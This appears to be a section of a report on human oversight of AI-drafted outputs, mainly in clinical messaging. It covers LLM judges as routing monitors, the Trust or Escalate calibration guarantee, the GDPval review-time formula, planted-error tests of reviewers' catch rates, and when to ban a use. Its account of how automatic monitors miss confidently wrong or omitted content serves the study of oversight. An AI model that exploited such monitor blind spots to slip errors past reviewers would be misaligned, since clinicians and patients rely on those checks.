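Giving a reviewer better support, such as the source document, can help more than adding a second reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. If having the document raised d to 50% for the medical message, a single review would prevent $250, compared with $146 for two independent reviews without it.

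### Sending doubtful outputs to people

Reviewers can also spend their time on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose a clinician has 100 minutes for 100 drafts. Reading each for one minute might catch 15% of the errors. If software could pick out 20 drafts that contain 60% of the errors, the clinician could give each of them five minutes. If the clinician caught 40% of the errors in those drafts, that would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of all errors in the same time.

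Disagreement between LLM judges is one possible signal that an output deserves more review. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an expert check of 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Three of the 11 claims that another LLM judge disputed were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 randomly chosen ones (2.2%). With so few errors, the exact ratio between these rates is very uncertain.

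The disputed claims were also rare. The estimated error rate for all accepted claims was 3.2%, which implies that about 4% of accepted claims were disputed and that these contained about a third of the errors. Checking only the disputed claims would use an expert's time very efficiently but leave most of the errors in place.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method, with a statistical guarantee, for deciding how much doubt is enough to call in a person. An LLM judge compares two answers while imitating up to five human raters, using a few example choices for each. If the imitated raters disagree, the judge's confidence is low. This measure of confidence works better than the probability the judge assigns to its own choice, which overstated GPT-4's agreement with people.

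The researchers then compared the judge with people on a calibration set, usually 500 pairs of answers. They started with a very strict confidence cut-off and lowered it until the judge's disagreement with people might exceed a chosen limit. To allow for luck, they used an upper bound on the disagreement rate instead of the observed rate. For example, suppose the limit is 15% and 200 pairs pass the cut-off:

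| Disagreements in 200 pairs | Observed rate | Upper bound (90% confidence) | Is the cut-off acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | About 13% | Yes |
| 24 | 12% | About 15.5% | No |

With the chosen cut-off, the guarantee is:

chance that people agree with the judge, when its confidence passes the cut-off ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the limit, 15% in the example. The guarantee can fail if the calibration set happens to be unrepresentative, but the probability of this is at most 10%.

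Pairs that don't pass go to a stronger, more expensive judge. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide. On votes from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, the judges decided 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

The guarantee covers agreement with people, not correctness. If most voters prefer a warm reply with the wrong dose, a judge's confident preference for that reply also counts as a success. A clinic could calibrate the judge against pharmacists' verdicts instead, but it would need a much stricter limit than 15% for serious errors. To guarantee an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 90% confidence, the clinic would need about 2,300 accepted replies without an error, for the same reason Utah would need so many error-free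 renewals. The guarantee also applies only on average and only while new outputs resemble the calibration set, so a judge can meet it and still be wrong on most questions about one rare drug.

Routing fails completely when a model is confidently wrong, because nobody reads the output. The clinic therefore has to check a random sample of the outputs that skip review, as in Utah, and should keep reviewing every output where a missed error could be fatal.

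*Scalable Oversight* (Retolaza Ardanaz, 2026), a master's thesis, tested automatic scores on 45 call summaries at KPN, a Dutch telecommunications company. The scores were useful mainly as a cautious way to choose summaries for human review, and they did not sharply separate acceptable summaries from unacceptable ones. Scores that matched people's judgements on KPN's summaries were not necessarily the best ones on a public sample of 100. A company can't assume that another company's cut-off will work on its own outputs.

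### Experts first, users later

An hour of an expert's time can be worth more spent testing a system before anyone uses it than reviewing its outputs afterward. Suppose a clinic sends 100,000 AI-drafted replies a year, and expert testing helps it choose a model whose rate of serious errors is 0.1 percentage points lower. That prevents 100 serious errors a year, or $5 million of harm at the illustrative $50,000 each, which would justify spending a lot on testing.

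*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examines how to divide this work. Small groups of experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote criteria for judging AI answers, first from the request alone and then after reading an answer. Five language models did the same. Experts focused on professional knowledge, and lay users on clarity and presentation. The models' criteria were more generic, and those written after seeing an answer mostly reflected what it already contained. When one answer recommended potentially harmful diets, an expert added a criterion to exclude them, but the models did not.

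The study proposes this order:

1. Experts write criteria before seeing any answers, so that a fluent answer doesn't lower their standards.
2. Language models add basic checks that the answer covers the whole request, and help turn vague criteria into precise ones.
3. Lay users judge clarity and tone while they test the product.
4. If the budget allows, experts return to look for errors and omissions in the answers.

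For the dizzy patient, a physician would write the criterion about other medicines in advance, and patients would later report whether the advice was clear. Nobody has yet tested the complete workflow in practice. It also relies on experts to predict the important failures, so skipping their final review to save money would be risky in medicine.

### When review uses up the time AI saves

A fast model saves little time if an expert has to check everything and redo the failures. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured this on 220 work tasks from 44 occupations. If an expert tries the model once and does the task from scratch when the result is unsatisfactory:

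expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R the review time and H the time an expert needs to do the task. The win rate, w, is how often experts preferred the model's work to a human expert's. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

| Model | Win rate | Speed without review or redoing | Speed with both | Cost advantage with both |
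|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times as fast | 0.87 times | 0.90 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.13 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |

Using GPT-4o made the work slower. With GPT-5's figures, AI saves time only if the win rate is above (M + R)/H, or about 28%, where M is the time the model takes, R is the time a person takes to review its output, and H is the time a person takes to do the task without AI.

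The newest models are much stronger than those in the table, but better answers alone can't eliminate review time. Even if experts accepted everything GPT-5 produced, the work would be only about 3.6 times as fast. The formula may exaggerate this limit, because reviewers get quicker as they become familiar with a model. It also assumes that experts redo every output judged worse than a human's, although some of those outputs would be good enough to use.

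The formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is about 1.8% of all tasks. An expert's work cost an average of $361 per task, and using GPT-5 with review saved about $54 of that. If reviewers catch a third of the catastrophic mistakes, the saving disappears once such a mistake costs about $4,400. If they catch 90%, the break-even cost rises to about $29,500. A full comparison would also subtract the catastrophic mistakes that human experts make, which the study didn't measure.

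### Measuring the catch rate

A clinic can estimate d by planting errors in drafts that experts have already checked. The errors should resemble the model's own, including omissions, and be few enough that reviewers don't become unusually alert.

In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians each handled 18 messages, four of which had faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project. That gave 80 chances to catch an error. The margin of error is roughly:

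2 × √(d × (1 − d) / number of chances)

For a catch rate of one-third and 80 chances, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The real margin would be wider, because the same four errors appeared repeatedly and one may have been especially easy or hard to spot. A clinic would do better to plant 80 different errors.

The clinic should count corrected errors rather than edited drafts. Physicians in that experiment sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to epocrates. Since they missed about two-thirds of the errors overall, they must have edited another fifth to a third of the faulty drafts without fixing the error.

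Results from planted errors may not carry over to real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested an automatic check for omissions that costs about $0.45 per note. It flagged 24.6% of notes with a planted omission and 2.7% of clean ones. On real notes from three commercial products, it flagged 51.7% of notes with a known omission, but also 22.4% of notes in which an earlier search had found no errors. Some of these may have contained omissions that the search missed. Even so, a clinic that used the 2.7% figure to plan its staffing would have far too few people to review the flagged notes. The clinic should also have experts examine a random sample of real outputs, with more time and fuller records than the usual reviewers get.

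### When to forbid a use

The cost rule compares review with no review, but a clinic also has to compare the reviewed AI draft with the alternative, usually a reply that a clinician writes alone. With the illustrative figures, a reviewed AI message costs $421 in remaining harm plus $10 for review, or $431. Suppose a clinician's own reply takes $20 of working time:

| Serious errors in clinicians' own replies | Expected cost per reply | Better choice |
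|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $250 + $20 = $270 | Forbid AI drafts |
| 1% | $500 + $20 = $520 | Use AI drafts with review |

The break-even point is a serious error rate of about 0.8% in a clinic's own replies. The same AI system with the same weak review could therefore be a mistake in one clinic and an improvement in another. Few clinics know this rate, so they should measure it before deciding.

Some uses deserve a ban even without a precise calculation. If reviewers can't see the fact that makes an output dangerous, as with the missing potassium result in Utah, d is close to zero and more reviewers won't help. If a chatbot must answer a distressed child within seconds, no one has time to intervene. In these cases, the company needs to change the system or exclude the use, as Character.AI did when it ended open-ended chat for minors.

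A ban can also cover only some uses of a model. Amoei and colleagues suggest restricting a model to the kinds of cases where its errors don't overlap too much with clinicians' errors, and setting a stricter limit in advance for cases that could cause serious harm. A clinic could let AI draft an explanation of a tablet's side effects but forbid it to propose a new dose, even if a physician reviews every draft.
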